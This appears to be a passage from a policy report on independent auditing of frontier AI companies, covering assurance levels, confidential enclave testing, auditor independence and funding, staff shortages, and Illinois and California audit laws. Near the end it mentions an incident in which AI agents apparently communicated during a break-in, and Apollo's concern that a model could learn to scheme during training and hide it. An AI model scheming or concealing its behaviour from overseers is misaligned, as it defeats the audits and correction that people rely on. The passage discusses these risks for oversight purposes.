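*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for dealing with these conflicts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI the same month on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Several of the paper's 48 authors work for groups that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

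The paper recommends that auditors examine a whole company instead of one model. An accurate audit of a well-behaved public product can still mislead if the company runs a riskier model internally. The 2026 incidents with unreleased OpenAI models support this.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
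|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Intentional concealment; abilities that take great skill to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; gaps between the company's rules and its practice | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
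| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception by people who have compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This claim is much weaker than saying the model is safe, and stating the level makes the difference harder to overlook. At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, which UK AISI could not do for GPT-5.5's safeguards.

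The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-2026 and the two highest levels during 2027, if investment began soon.

Auditors at the higher levels would see trade secrets, so the proposal relies on secure access. They might work on company premises or on monitored devices, and the company would promise not to train its models on the test questions. In August 2026 AVERI and Google tried a technical solution on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. They tested it in an enclave, a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind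 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and AVERI could not see the model's weights.

The pilot still required trust in Google. MINT reports that AVERI could not inspect all of the code and that Google's own services verified the enclave. The test showed that the method can work on a small model, but the public did not learn from it how safe that model is, because AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and published no safety score.

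### Rules for auditors and a body to inspect them

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit. Auditing firms would keep audits separate from consulting, avoid depending heavily on one client and disclose their financial ties. People would have to wait before auditing a former employer in the AI industry or taking a job with a company they had audited. A company could not make payment depend on the audit's result. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

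The paper also proposes a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The AI version would be a nonprofit able to pay more than the government does, but government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation for serious failures. To limit capture, it would need several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

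No such board exists for AI, and creating one would do little about outsiders who are not auditors. Amazon could still have warned officials about Fable 5, and the board would have had no authority to examine the warning.

### Cost, capture and the shortage of auditors

A very tentative estimate puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Such sums are trivial for a company the size of Anthropic, but a small developer might cancel a launch to avoid them. Requiring audits only of large companies would mostly solve this problem, though it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

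Capture is a more serious problem. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares private AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if one refused the top grade. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, while investors and lenders lost far more.

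Brundage and colleagues share this worry and suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay auditors. They do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well each works. Brundage has since suggested that companies might pay auditors without selecting them. Anthropic has endorsed a common fund, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but CNBC reported in October that the industry still had not settled how to pay evaluators. A fund would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but they could still limit what the auditor sees, so the fund would work best alongside a legal right of access.

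The shortage of auditors may take longest to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. At the time, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that the group must compete directly with AI companies for people who understand the latest models. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the best candidates have worked for those companies or own their shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving such people narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, and training academics to do more of the work.

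Accounting firms could supply more staff, but they know much less about AI. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that these firms know how to check whether an organisation follows its own rules, while AI evaluators know how to test models. Few groups can do both. If the law requires more audits than competent people can perform, audits may be rushed, and a rushed audit with an official signature could mislead people more than having no audit at all.

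### Conflict statements, replies and later reviews

Evaluators can disclose conflicts of interest without any new institution. METR and AVERI already publish their funding policies, and METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Under AEF-1, an industry standard, evaluators should also disclose financial dependence on the companies they assess. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they have to guess by how much. For example, METR's admission that it omitted unflattering claims is useful, but readers still don't know what the claims were.

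A developer should be able to answer a finding before it causes harm. METR, for example, sent the four companies a draft of its risk report a week before publication and made small corrections in response, but did not ask for their approval. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* similarly argues that companies may correct facts but should not be able to suppress a conclusion. It suggests that an independent security reviewer decide which details are too dangerous to publish, and that the public version record any serious disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive has said evaluators should publish key findings without company control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. A written right of reply would have helped Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department's order gave no reasons it could answer.

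The best example of a review after the event is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the company's AI agents had communicated. But OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude how the behaviour arose in training, which is arguably the most important question for preventing another incident. Apollo wants outsiders to examine training runs too, because a model might learn to scheme partway through and hide it by the end. Apollo intends to offer such assessments itself.

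Those reviews examine developers. No outside review is known to have examined whether an adviser's warning justified restricting a model. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would be an obvious candidate for one, but it remains private. Evaluators sometimes report their own failures. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

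### Legal duties and protection for private verifiers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Under a law signed in July 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year from 2028 and publish a summary. The auditor may not share a financial interest with the developer and must have access to expertise in frontier AI safety, but does not need a licence. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

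California regulates the auditors instead. Under two laws signed in September 2026, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws do not require developers to commission audits. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years, which should make a bad audit easier to investigate. They can also apply for a voluntary state credential as "independent verification organizations".

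At the federal level, companies have only promised to accept outside review. The six that signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026 agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the reports. The accord does not name any auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

Requiring audits by law can also make them shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right, since a law can force a reluctant company to let auditors in but can't easily make its staff volunteer what they know.

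Protection from lawsuits is harder to design. Under one of California's laws, an audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm. That gives companies a reason to commission audits, but if the protection is too generous, a poor audit could leave victims without compensation. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad immunity in return for shallow audits.

Brundage and colleagues want to protect auditors who act in good faith, because a developer could sue over a finding that hurt its share price, and a small auditor might refuse to audit the riskiest models for fear of being sued. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would not let both the auditor and the developer escape liability for the same harm. There is no clear example of a law that protects AI auditors in this way. The closest is the EU code, whose signatories promise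 not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.
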